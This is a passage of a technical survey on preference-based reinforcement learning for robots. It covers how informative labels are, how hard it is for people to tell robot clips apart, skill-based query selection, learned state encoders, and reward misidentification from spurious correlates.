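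### The information in one label

Even when a random segment contains something relevant, a label on it may be worth little. This is easiest to calculate for a linear reward with weights $\theta$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two segments' summed features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher prefers the first segment with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta\cdot\Delta})$. Write $y=1$ if the teacher picks the first segment and $y=0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer and its gradient are

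$$\ell(\theta)=y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p),\qquad \nabla\ell(\theta)=(y-p)\,\Delta.$$

The average of $(y-p)^2$ is $p(1-p)$, so the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one answer separates nearby values of $\theta$, is

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^{\top}\big]=p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

Information from separate labels adds up. With many labels, the variance of the fitted weights is roughly the inverse of the total information. The following table shows this calculation for a single feature with $\theta=1$.

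| Difference $\Delta$ | Chance that the better segment wins | Information per label | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | about 230 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | about 22,000 |

A label at $\Delta=0.1$ carries about 1/79 of the information of a label at $\Delta=1$, although its outcome is harder to predict. The factor $p(1-p)$ is slightly larger for the near-tie, at 0.249 against 0.197, but $\Delta^2$ is a hundred times smaller. A program that chooses the query whose answer it can least predict would therefore choose a nearly useless one. Very large differences are also uninformative, as Sun and colleagues point out. The most useful pairs lie near $\Delta=2.4$, where the better segment wins about nine times in ten.

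Comparisons between random segments tend to give little information because random movements cancel out. Suppose that forward speed takes an independent value at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The summed speeds of two 50-step segments then typically differ by $10s$. If one policy kept up a speed of $s$ and another stood still, their segments would differ by $50s$. As long as both differences are small enough for $p$ to stay near one half, the random pair gives about 1/25 as much information as the other pair. A real robot has momentum, so its speed changes gradually and the gap between the two pairs is smaller.

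The calculation assumes a teacher whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. A scripted teacher that never errs answers even near-ties correctly, and when the reward has several features, those answers help determine their relative weights. Experiments with perfect scripted teachers therefore understate how much random behaviour hinders reward learning.

### Can people tell the segments apart?

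In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make more mistakes when two clips have similar true returns. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and chose the one that better met an instruction, such as running as fast as possible. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in true return and collected labels on 60 queries for each difference. As the difference shrank, the labels matched the true reward less often. The researchers did the labelling themselves and knew the tasks well, so people new to the robots would probably make at least as many mistakes. With 60 queries per group, a match rate of 80% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the data can show a trend but not a precise error rate at any one difference.

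The margin condition in Luo and colleagues' theorem limits near-ties of this kind. People may also decline to answer them, which the standard formula leaves out. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) let labellers skip unclear pairs. The labellers answered more often and more accurately when the difference in return was larger. The researchers then compared two ways of choosing queries on a walking task, with three runs of 100 labels each. When the program chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, people found 53% of the queries clear, 67% of their answers matched the true reward, and the trained agents scored 266. When it chose pairs that it expected to be easy to tell apart, the figures were 63%, 87% and 421.

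If the mistakes fall at random, a binary answer that is right 67% of the time carries at most 0.08 bits of information, compared with 0.44 bits at 87%, so each of the more accurate labels could be about five times as informative. These labellers were also the researchers, and with three runs per method, the scores are quite uncertain.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) asked five participants the same 105 queries about a simulated four-legged robot. For each query, participants compared two videos with a reference video, looking only at the height and tilt of the robot's body. They answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time for the most similar pairs, but everyone could decide when the differences were largest. When participants did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, so the option to abstain removed many of the errors. An answer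 took about seven seconds on average, longer than the 2017 contractors needed.

A skipped query produces no label but still takes the teacher's time. Some scripted teachers now simulate skipping. The one in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) discards a query if neither segment's return reaches a set fraction of the average over the stored behaviour. It also makes several kinds of mistakes on the queries it answers.

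None of these human studies tested the random movements of an untrained robot. The participants in *DAPPER*, for instance, saw only policies that had finished training and walked steadily. Extending the argument about similar returns to random behaviour is therefore an extrapolation, though a plausible one, because nearly all segments of a flailing robot have low returns. *CLARIFY* gives it some support. The stored data came from agents' training histories, and for several tasks Mu and colleagues had to include longer histories than an earlier benchmark did, because otherwise every method failed with a scripted teacher that skipped close pairs. For a task in which a robot arm pulls a handle, they lengthened the history from 100,000 steps to 250,000. The shorter history presumably contained too few pairs with a clear winner.

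### Comparing skills instead of random movements

Lee and colleagues added an exploration phase to PEBBLE because queries about random behaviour waste labels. Mu and colleagues later argued in *S-EPOA* that exploring many states is not enough, since an agent can do so without producing two behaviours that a person can tell apart. Their agent therefore learns a set of distinct skills before the first query.

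The policy receives an extra input $z$, which stands for a skill, and learns from the intrinsic reward

$$r^{\text{int}}=\log q(s\mid z)-\log p(s).$$

Here $q(s\mid z)$ estimates how common a state is under skill $z$, and $p(s)$ how common it is overall. The reward is high when a state is typical of the current skill but rare overall, so the agent learns to behave differently for different values of $z$. For example, one skill might make the robot crawl and another make it roll over.

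When the time comes to ask, the program draws pairs of segments from these skills and gives each pair the score

$$\big(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\big)\big(1+\operatorname{Var}P\big).$$

$R(z)$ is the estimated return of a skill, and $\operatorname{Var}P$ measures how much the ensemble's predictions of the teacher's answer vary. The program rescales both terms to lie between 0 and 1, so neither can dominate, and queries the teacher about the highest-scoring pairs. It then fits the reward model as usual and continues training from the skill with the highest estimated return.

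The first factor is included because disagreement alone favours near-ties. Mu and colleagues show that this holds approximately when an ensemble's errors have the same spread on every segment. In a real ensemble, errors are probably larger on unfamiliar behaviour, so disagreement may also favour new segments.

For the main tests, the researchers used a scripted teacher that answers at random when the returns of the two full runs differ by less than a threshold, set as a fraction of the recent average return. With that fraction at 0.3, the share of queries in which the teacher could tell the two runs apart changed as follows.

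| Task | Ensemble disagreement | Skill-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

The gain is large for the two simpler robots and small for the four-legged one. On every task, more than half of the answers were still random. When people labelled 20 queries per run, their labels also matched the true reward more often on S-EPOA's queries than on queries from three other methods.

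S-EPOA learned better policies than the methods it was compared with on most tasks, but its lead was sometimes narrow. With 500 queries, it scored 444 and SURF, a variant of PEBBLE that adds automatic labels, scored 404. With 2,000 queries, the scores were 507 and 488. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On three robot-arm tasks, the budget was 30,000 labels, far more than anyone would collect from a person.

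In an ablation on the running four-legged robot, learning skills in advance improved the results with either way of choosing queries, and skill-based selection improved them further. S-EPOA also learned faster when the scripted teacher never erred, so avoiding wrong answers cannot be the whole explanation. The wider range of behaviour probably helps by itself. The comparison with PEBBLE was unequal, however, because S-EPOA used between 500,000 and a million environment steps to learn skills, while PEBBLE used 9,000 to explore. The extra steps matter little in a simulator but would be hard to collect on a physical robot. The estimate $R(z)$ also comes from the learned reward model, so in the first rounds S-EPOA compares skills using a model trained on hardly any labels.

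### How a bad start carries over

A reward model assigns rewards even before it has seen a label, because its network starts with random weights. In *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, Verma and Kambhampati (2023) plotted these initial rewards for small grid worlds in which an agent moves from the top left corner to the bottom right. Although the weights came from standard, evenly spread distributions, the rewards peaked at arbitrary cells. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, the agent did much better when the peaks happened to line up with the goal than when they did not.

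The patches also affect the queries, because an agent that follows them keeps returning to the same cells. Verma and Kambhampati report that many of the first queries showed two extremely similar trajectories. Their remedy needs no labels. The agent first explores for 15 episodes, and the program then trains the reward model to predict the same value, such as 0.4, for every state the agent visited. After that, the PEBBLE algorithm runs as usual.

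On a 7 by 7 grid, averaged over three runs, this gave better and steadier results than the standard initialisations. Setting all weights to zero gave equally steady but poor results, probably because such a network receives almost no gradient. On a 15 by 15 grid, the method also beat the one standard initialisation it was compared with. However, results from grids of at most 225 cells are weak evidence about robots, because a program can make the rewards uniform only on states the agent has visited, and in a high-dimensional space most states remain unvisited.

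Christiano and colleagues collected a first batch of labels before training, so the agent started with rewards fitted to random behaviour instead of arbitrary ones. Those rewards can still be badly wrong elsewhere. If the early labels make the reward model roughly correct, the agent improves, its segments differ more, and the next labels carry more information. If they mislead the model, the teacher has to use later labels to correct it. The effects of good or bad luck in the early labels therefore grow during training, which may be one reason why results vary so much between runs.

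Kadokawa and colleagues describe a related problem they call policy bias. In the usual loop, each new policy is a small update of the last one, so its behaviour changes slowly even when the reward model has changed a lot. To test this, they used a scripted annotator that could distinguish every pair. An agent that kept updating a single policy still needed more queries than their method, which trains a new policy from scratch after each reward model update and compares it with earlier policies.

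Restarting alone didn't solve the problem. Kadokawa and colleagues also reward each new policy for behaving in ways the annotator can distinguish from those of earlier policies. When the annotator could distinguish only large differences, a version without this reward needed more than three times as many queries. The full method used extra computing time for retraining but needed fewer rounds, and its total time was about half that of the fastest single-policy version.

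Another mismatch arises when queries come from old experience, because the labels may improve the reward model in states that the policy no longer visits. *SENIOR* (2025) describes an existing remedy, which takes queries from the agent's recent experience. This keeps the labels relevant to what the agent is doing now, but it doesn't help at the beginning, when all recent experience is random.

### How the two obstacles multiply

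The information formula also shows why high dimensionality and random behaviour are worse together. Take any direction $v$ in feature space. A label's information about the reward in that direction is

$$v^{\top}I(\theta)\,v=p(1-p)\,(v\cdot\Delta)^2.$$

If the agent never varies its behaviour along $v$, then $v\cdot\Delta=0$ in every query, and the teacher's labels give no information about $v$, however many there are. For example, queries from a robot that never gets off the floor give no evidence about which ways of walking people prefer.

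Now suppose that there are $d$ features, that their differences are uncorrelated across queries, and that feature $j$ typically differs by $s_j$ between two segments. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most one quarter, $N$ labels give at most $N s_j^2/4$ units of information about the weight on that feature. If the expected squared error of the whole weight vector is to fall to $\varepsilon^2$, the number of labels must be at least about

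$$N\approx\frac{4}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{s_j^2}.$$

The sum equals the number of features times the average of $1/s_j^2$. The dimensionality determines the number of features, and the agent's behaviour determines the average. The table gives the minimum for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Features | All differ by about 1 | Two differ by about 1, the others by about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 800 |
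| 10 | 4,000 | about 321,000 |
| 17 | 6,800 | about 601,000 |

Each extra feature requires 400 more labels when behaviour is varied, but 40,000 more if random behaviour hardly varies the extra features. So even a linear reward can take a great many labels to learn when the agent that supplies the segments acts at random. Wrong weights on the neglected features begin to matter when the policy improves enough to vary those features.

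Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a similar result for reward models in general. They say a dataset has low connectivity if two reward functions can nearly agree on the compared pairs but differ where the model will be used, because the labels then give little evidence for one over the other. Their error bound is inversely proportional to the connectivity. For linear rewards, the connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features, so the bound depends on how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least.

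In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues with 16 items and a small neural network, low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but raising connectivity helped only when the items' true scores differed enough. That fits the one-dimensional calculation, in which a feature that varies is still uninformative if the differences are tiny. Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four language-model datasets and tested them on questions from one of the four. Of the other three, the dataset with the highest connectivity gave 78% accuracy, compared with 74% and 75% for the two with larger score differences. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from differences in subject matter.

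Kadokawa and colleagues came closest to testing this on a robot. They used the same four-legged robot throughout and raised the number of features in the target behaviour from two to four and then six. The number of queries needed tended to rise. With six features, earlier methods produced very few pairs that the scripted annotator could tell apart.

Part of this result comes from the annotator's formula, which adds up the errors on all features and divides by the square root of the number of features. If two behaviours differ in the same two features, the measured difference is 1.7 times smaller in the six-feature task than in the two-feature task, but the threshold for noticing it stays the same. It is unknown whether people's judgement deteriorates in the same way. Kadokawa and colleagues think it may, but their human participants compared only two features.

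### What early random clips are good for

A program should still include some random clips, even though they contain little information. Any newly trained agent begins by acting randomly, so the reward model has to give sensible rewards for that behaviour too. A small difference between random clips, such as falling later in one of them, can show the agent which way to improve.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether learned rewards work for a new agent. They trained reward models on the half-cheetah with a scripted teacher, froze them, and used each one to train five new agents from random weights. They kept the number of labels constant but varied how many steps the original agent trained between batches of queries, for totals of one million to eight million steps. They trained ten reward models at each setting.

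With eight million training steps instead of one million, the original agents collected more true reward, but agents trained afterwards on the frozen reward models collected less. In an example dataset from the longer training, nearly all the segments had high true reward, while the dataset from the shorter training covered the whole range from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a dataset of mostly high-reward segments gives the reward model little guidance about how to get from random behaviour to good behaviour.

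That explanation is still a hypothesis, because the researchers did not put low-reward clips back into the dataset to see whether the new agents recovered. They also found no significant effect of longer training in small environments with discrete states. If the explanation is right, it supports using varied clips more than random ones. The missing clips included those from the middle of training, when the robot was improving, and these may be more useful than clips of it moving at random.

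Their other experiment shows how much harm a gap in the data can do. An agent in a two-room world earned reward for staying in the inner room, so its clips contained little of the outer one. A single reward model sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards to states in the outer room. Some new agents pursued those rewards and earned almost nothing, although others did better than the original agent. Averaging five reward models reduced the spurious rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. Averaging made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only those agents would have missed the problem.

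Some of these failures don't matter if the reward model will be discarded once the policy trained alongside it is finished. But when the reward model has to train other agents, some early clips are worth labelling. None of these studies varied the share of random clips while keeping everything else fixed, so how many to include is an open question. The answer may depend on the reward model's inputs. In *DAPPER*, every new policy started from random weights and learned successfully from a reward model fitted only to clips of trained policies. But that model received at most six hand-chosen features, and separate constraints kept the robot walking forward at the right speed.

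## Can the reward be learned in fewer dimensions?

Kadokawa and colleagues chose the right features by hand in *DAPPER*, but nobody can do this for most tasks. However, the agent produces thousands of unlabelled states for every label, and a program can learn a compact description of states from them. The labels then only have to determine how that description maps to reward.

### Splitting the reward model

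The reward model is then $\hat r(s,a)=h(f(s),a)$. The encoder $f$ turns a state of $d$ values into $p$ numbers, with $p$ much smaller than $d$, and the head $h$ turns those numbers and the action into a reward. The encoder is learned from unlabelled experience and the head from labels.

Zhu and colleagues' rate suggests that a linear head needs about $100p$ labels to reach an error of 0.1, ignoring constants. That is 10,000 labels for a description of 100 numbers, compared with 2.8 million for the raw pixel input of the 2017 Atari agents. The reduction depends on the reward being a simple function of the $p$ numbers. For example, a compressed image file contains the whole picture, but you can't tell whether a robot is upright from a weighted sum of the file's bytes.

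Another approach leaves the input alone and restricts the form of the reward. A low-rank reward is a sum of a few products,

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k(s)\,v_k(a),$$

so the learner can estimate functions of the state and functions of the action separately. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Low-Rank Matrix Estimation* applies this structure to the long-term values of actions. With a simulator that can start from any state, the exponent in the number of samples falls from the sum of the state and action dimensions, plus two, to the larger of them, plus two. For the half-cheetah, halving the error then takes $2^{19}$ times the samples, about 524,000, instead of 34 million. That is still hopeless for human labels, and the result covers numerical observations, not comparisons.

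### Bowling from pixels

*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used an encoder and a small head to let people teach an agent the Atari game Bowling. The trainers rated the agent's behaviour as it played, rather than comparing clips.

1. A random policy plays the game in a simulator, and the program stores the screens. A state consists of the two latest greyscale images of 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 values.
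2. The program trains an autoencoder on these states. The encoder $f$ reduces each state to 100 numbers, and a decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the images from them. Training minimises the average of $\|s-g(f(s))\|^2$.
3. The program freezes the encoder's 76,035 weights and adds a head with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions. The head has about 2,000 weights, and these are all that the trainer's ratings have to determine.
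4. A person watches the agent play at about 20 steps per second and rates what it does. People react late, so each rating applies to the actions of the previous 0.2 to 4 seconds.
5. A feedback replay buffer stores every rating with the actions it applies to. The program updates the head after each new rating, and also every ten steps on ratings drawn from the buffer. Trainers gave about one rating every 25 steps, so the buffer more than tripled the number of updates.
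6. The agent always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does no planning, so the trainer has to judge actions with their later effects in mind.

Nine people each practised for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 ratings. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainer. Two standard algorithms that learned from the game's score achieved nothing useful in the same time, and published results for such algorithms were still poor after 50 million steps or more.

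The original TAMER method, which fits a linear function to the pixels, also failed. But Deep TAMER also differs from it in network and loss, and makes many more updates per rating. Warnell and colleagues never tried Deep TAMER without the pre-trained encoder, so the encoder's contribution is unknown. Bowling also suits an encoder trained on random play, because the whole game takes place on one screen and even a random player throws balls and hits pins. In a game with several levels, random play would produce training images of only the first level.

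*FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020) averaged 187 points on Bowling, compared with about 180 for Deep TAMER, and its description includes no pre-trained encoder. Trainers marked stored actions and states as good or bad, or said they weren't sure. An ensemble of ten output heads for actions and ten for states, all sharing the same image layers, learned to predict the marks. When the heads agreed closely enough, the agent received a small bonus on top of the game's own reward. The agent matched a human expert on Skiing. With a single head instead of ten, the Bowling agent did worse than the human expert.

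The two Bowling scores don't show which design needs less feedback, because FRESH also learned from the game's score. Xiao and colleagues collected 500 marks for Bowling and 5,000 for Skiing from random play. The program ranked 100 random games by score and showed the trainer the highest-scoring first, which it couldn't have done without a known reward.

### Predicting what happens next

An autoencoder has to reproduce the whole image, whether or not it matters for behaviour. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, instead train the encoder to predict the effects of actions. It combines a state and an action into a vector $z_t$, from which a small network predicts the encoding of the next state. Training minimises

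$$-\cos(\hat y_{t+1},\,y_{t+1}),$$

where $\hat y_{t+1}$ and $y_{t+1}$ are short versions of the predicted and actual encodings. The loss is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. A linear layer on $z_t$ then gives the reward. Actions with similar outcomes get similar vectors, so a label on one of them also affects the predicted reward of the others.

The program updates the encoder on all stored experience before each batch of queries. The encoder can therefore adapt to states that the agent reaches only later in training, which Deep TAMER's frozen encoder cannot do. In a contrastive version of the loss, the network must pick the true next state out of a batch of candidates.

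Metcalf and colleagues added both versions to PEBBLE and tested them with a scripted teacher that never makes mistakes. The table gives the average return during training, over ten runs, relative to an agent trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With cosine loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Two-legged walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
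| Four-legged robot | 50 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Four-legged robot | 500 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Half-cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Half-cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In the paper's table, training with 50 labels reached PEBBLE's result with 500 only for the four-legged robot, and only with the cosine loss. On the other two tasks it came close but fell short, although the abstract claims that 50 labels perform as well as 500 on all three. The improvement at 50 labels is still large, up to a factor of three on the walker.

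The case is stronger when the agent learns from images, where the input dimension is much higher. With images, a dynamics-aware reward trained on 50 labels beat a reward without dynamics trained on 500 on every locomotion task, by 0.53 to 0.36 in one example. On some tasks, including the half-cheetah, PEBBLE learned no usable reward from images, even with the new loss added. Metcalf and colleagues also tried an auxiliary task that used altered copies of the images without predicting the future. With 50 labels on the walker, it scored 0.056 and PEBBLE scored 0.055, so the gain seems to come from learning the dynamics rather than from extra training in general.

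On robot-arm tasks, the encoder in the cosine version often collapsed, giving every state the same vector. This makes the next state perfectly predictable but the vector useless. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the high similarity between observations in these tasks. The contrastive version avoided the problem, since a constant vector can't be used to distinguish the true next state from the others, but it helped less than it did on locomotion tasks. On a button-pressing task, it scored 0.49 with 2,500 labels, compared with 0.37 for PEBBLE, and with 10,000 labels the two were level.

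The gains were also smaller with a slower learning algorithm, whose stored experience was less varied. An encoder can only learn the dynamics of states the agent has visited, so the experience of an agent that flails on the floor is poor data both for training the encoder and for getting feedback from the teacher.

### Using distances between states

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, arrange states by how long the agent takes to get from one to another. They take the output of the reward network's second-to-last layer as an embedding $e(s)$. For two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ from the same run, with $j>i$, they add the loss

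$$\big(\|e(s_i)-e(s_j)\|^2-(j-i)\big)^2.$$

States a few steps apart get nearby embeddings, and therefore similar rewards. The number of steps between two states depends on the policy, so the program uses only the most recent runs.

This loss uses a distance between embeddings that is the same in both directions, but a robot can fall over in a few steps and may need many to get up again. The experiments don't address this weakness.

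A second loss is based on the assumption that the teacher would have liked every unlabelled run. It moves the predicted rewards of these runs closer to those of segments the teacher preferred and further from those of segments the teacher rejected. The assumption is plainly wrong for an untrained agent, because most of its runs fail, but it becomes more reasonable as the agent improves.

The combination nevertheless worked well with a scripted teacher. With at most 1,000 labels, the four-legged robot reached a return of about 980, level with an agent that had the true reward, while PEBBLE reached about 400. With at most 10,000 labels, a robot arm swept an object into a hole almost every time, compared with a published success rate of about 75% for SURF, the PEBBLE variant with automatic labels. Each loss also beat PEBBLE when used alone. However, the evidence covers only these two tasks.

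### Borrowing from earlier tasks

Data from opening windows and drawers should help a robot learn the reward for opening a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, therefore pre-train the reward model on labels from earlier tasks. Their algorithm, model-agnostic meta-learning, looks for starting weights that a little training can adapt to any of those tasks. Write $L(\psi,D_i)$ for the preference loss of weights $\psi$ on the labels from task $i$. Pre-training minimises

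$$\sum_i L\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla L(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big),$$

which is the total loss after one gradient step of size $\alpha$ on each task. On a new task, the program returns to the starting weights after every batch of queries and adapts them to all the labels so far. The input keeps its full length, but the labels only have to select a reward from among those close to the starting point.

Hejna and Sadigh pre-trained on ten tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, and tested on six others. Their agents solved almost all of the new tasks with a twentieth of PEBBLE's labels, while PEBBLE itself learned little with that few. PEBBLE had used as many as 50,000 labels on some Meta-World tasks, so a twentieth can still be 2,500.

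That count excludes the labels used for pre-training. The ten tasks each had 25 variations, with 6,000 labelled pairs per variation, for a total of 1.5 million labels. A program computed them from known rewards, but people working at three to five seconds per label would need 1,250 to 2,100 hours. If pre-training then saved 47,500 labels on every new task, it would take about 32 tasks to save as many labels as it used. Where earlier rewards are unknown but earlier policies exist, Hejna and Sadigh suggest reducing the labelling work by treating the behaviour of each task's own policy as better at that task than the behaviour of the other policies.

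The pre-training data also came mainly from scripted experts with some noise added. Only two of the 52 episodes for each variation were purely random. The reward model was therefore pre-trained on successful behaviour that an untrained agent would rarely produce, so the saving comes partly from better data, not only from a simpler learning problem.

Four people also trained a simple simulated arm to reach a target, giving 48 labels for each method. All four got better results with the pre-trained model than with PEBBLE, but they began to decline when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers matched the true reward. On two Meta-World tasks, one experienced labeller found the queries easier to answer with the pre-trained model, probably because it sent the robot towards objects and made the clips easier to tell apart.

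Pre-training can also constrain learning too much. Hejna and Sadigh give the example of closing a door, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into it. PEBBLE made some progress on this task with human labels, but the pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first. In a reaching task on a physical arm, their method stopped about 6 cm from the target on average, compared with 11 to 13 cm for PEBBLE, but this was still outside the 2.5 cm that they counted as success.

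### Letting people choose the features

Unlabelled experience doesn't show which features people care about, so Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) that a robot should ask a person to teach it a missing feature directly. Their *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method so that a person can teach every feature from scratch before teaching the reward.

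Suppose someone wants a robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The person guides the arm from above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. Bobu and colleagues call this movement a feature trace. The feature, here closeness to the laptop, is strongest at the start and falls along the way, so each state ranks higher on it than every later state. A trace of $n$ states gives $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 1,225 for 50 states, although neighbouring states are so similar that these comparisons carry far less information than 1,225 independent labels. A neural network learns the feature from the traces, and the robot then learns from demonstrations or corrections how much each feature matters.

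On a physical arm with seven joints, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. In an online study with a simulated arm, novices taught features that were good enough to help. When people taught the whole reward from scratch, the feature-based method usually beat a network trained directly on raw states, but the advantage was less clear when the features came from novices. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports a less favourable comparison. Whenever the robot lacked a feature, that paper's own method did better without any separate feature lessons, even though the feature-based robot received ten traces for each missing feature. Both groups were testing their own method against a rival, so the disagreement is hard to settle from these results.

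Feature traces also work only if a person can steer the robot through the relevant states. This is easy when the feature is distance from a laptop, but harder when it is something like slowing down near objects, and few people could guide a two-legged robot through a series of better and worse gaits.

### Uncertainty in the last layer

With a good encoder, most of what the labels still have to settle lies in the head. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use this to estimate uncertainty cheaply. They fit the reward model as usual and then approximate the plausible values of the last layer's weights by a normal distribution. Its mean is the fitted weights and its covariance is $H^{-1}$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two options' inputs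 to the last layer, the variance of the predicted difference in reward is

$$\Delta^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta.$$

Apart from a regularisation term, $H$ is the sum of the Fisher information $p(1-p)\Delta\Delta^{\top}$ over all labels, with learned features in place of given ones. It has about 262,000 entries for a last layer of 512 weights, but would have 36 trillion for six million weights. The program uses the variance to choose its queries.

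Cercola and colleagues tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard optimisation problem with a narrow, curved valley, in 2, 5, 10 and 50 dimensions. They compared the method with one that modelled the function with a Gaussian process, which predicts values from the similarity between points. In two dimensions, the new method's final error was 44% lower, averaged over five runs. In five dimensions, it reached the other method's final error 200 queries sooner.

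In ten dimensions, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the new method completed all 4,000. In 50 dimensions, the Gaussian process couldn't run at all, and the new method was still improving when it reached the ten-hour limit. Each of these larger tests had only three runs. They are better evidence that computation limits the Gaussian process than that the new method needs fewer labels, because the two methods were never compared at the full number of queries.

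Even the computing limit may be specific to the program used. A Gaussian process stores a matrix of similarities whose size depends on the number of points, not on their dimension. For the 1,300 points in 650 comparisons, that matrix takes up about 14 megabytes of the machine's 13 gigabytes of memory. The 50-dimensional function also has a simple structure, since each term involves at most two neighbouring variables.

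A further test on a small language model compared the method with ordinary reward learning on randomly chosen pairs. Another reward model supplied the labels. After 1,400 labels, accuracy on new pairs was 59.7% with the method and 56.1% without it, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 labels, in a single run, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Without the method, accuracy was lower after 3,500 labels than after 1,400, which suggests that chance differences between runs are not much smaller than the effect. Both versions used the same network, so the gain comes from choosing better queries rather than from having fewer dimensions.

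### When the description leaves something out

A compact description can discard something that people care about. If two states have the same encoding $f(s)$, no head can give them different rewards for the same action. Leaving actions aside, the mean squared error of any reward model built on $f$ is at least

$$\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(r^*(s)\mid f(s))\big],$$

the average variation in true reward among states that the encoder doesn't distinguish. More labels cannot reduce it.

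Compression can still be worthwhile when labels are scarce. By the linear rate, ignoring constants, a model with 17 features has a squared error of about $17/N$ after $N$ labels. Suppose a model with five features has an error of $5/N$, plus 0.01 from what it leaves out, which more labels can't reduce. The smaller model is better up to 1,200 labels, after which the full model is better.

What an encoder discards depends on how it was trained. An autoencoder tends to lose small objects. If a ball covers 20 of an image's 25,600 pixels, omitting it changes less than 0.1% of the image and so adds little to the reconstruction error, even if the ball is central to the game. An encoder trained to predict the future tends to keep information that helps with prediction, which may not include a fragile object that stands still in the background.

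### When it keeps the wrong thing

A description can also retain a feature that correlates with the reward in the data but doesn't determine it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave reward models 52,326 labels per task and all the information needed to compute the true reward. The models predicted preferences between new trajectories from the same source very well, but the policies trained on them did badly, as the following averages over three runs show.

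| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The learned reward was higher for this than for the behaviour of a policy trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the reward model, not the policy training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion. It gives a related example from the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.

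Part of the reaching result supports the case for fewer dimensions. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the model also received the joint angles and velocities. As Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, performance improved almost linearly. But they knew which inputs to remove. An encoder trained on unlabelled data is likely to keep joint velocities, because they vary a lot and help to predict the next state.

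In the feeding task, removing dimensions would not have solved the problem, because computing the right reward requires the spoon's position. The reward depended on the distance from the spoon to the mouth, and nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front. The model learned to reward a low signed difference in position instead of a short distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Only clips with the spoon behind the head could have revealed the mistake.

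### How serious is the objection?

Tien and colleagues used a fixed set of trajectories from expert policies with added noise. Had they kept querying the teacher during training, as is usual, the spinning arm would soon have appeared in a query, and the teacher could have rejected it. They point to better data coverage and continued querying as ways to separate causes from correlates. The dynamics-aware, distance-based and few-shot methods all continue to query the teacher during training, and their experiments measure the true reward or success of the resulting policy, so a seriously misleading encoder would have produced poor results.

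However, those experiments are a lenient test of what an encoder might lose. Their scripted teachers' preferences depend on speed, posture and object positions, which any description of the dynamics is likely to retain. A person may also care whether a robot scrapes the floor or looks threatening, which scripted rewards rarely include.

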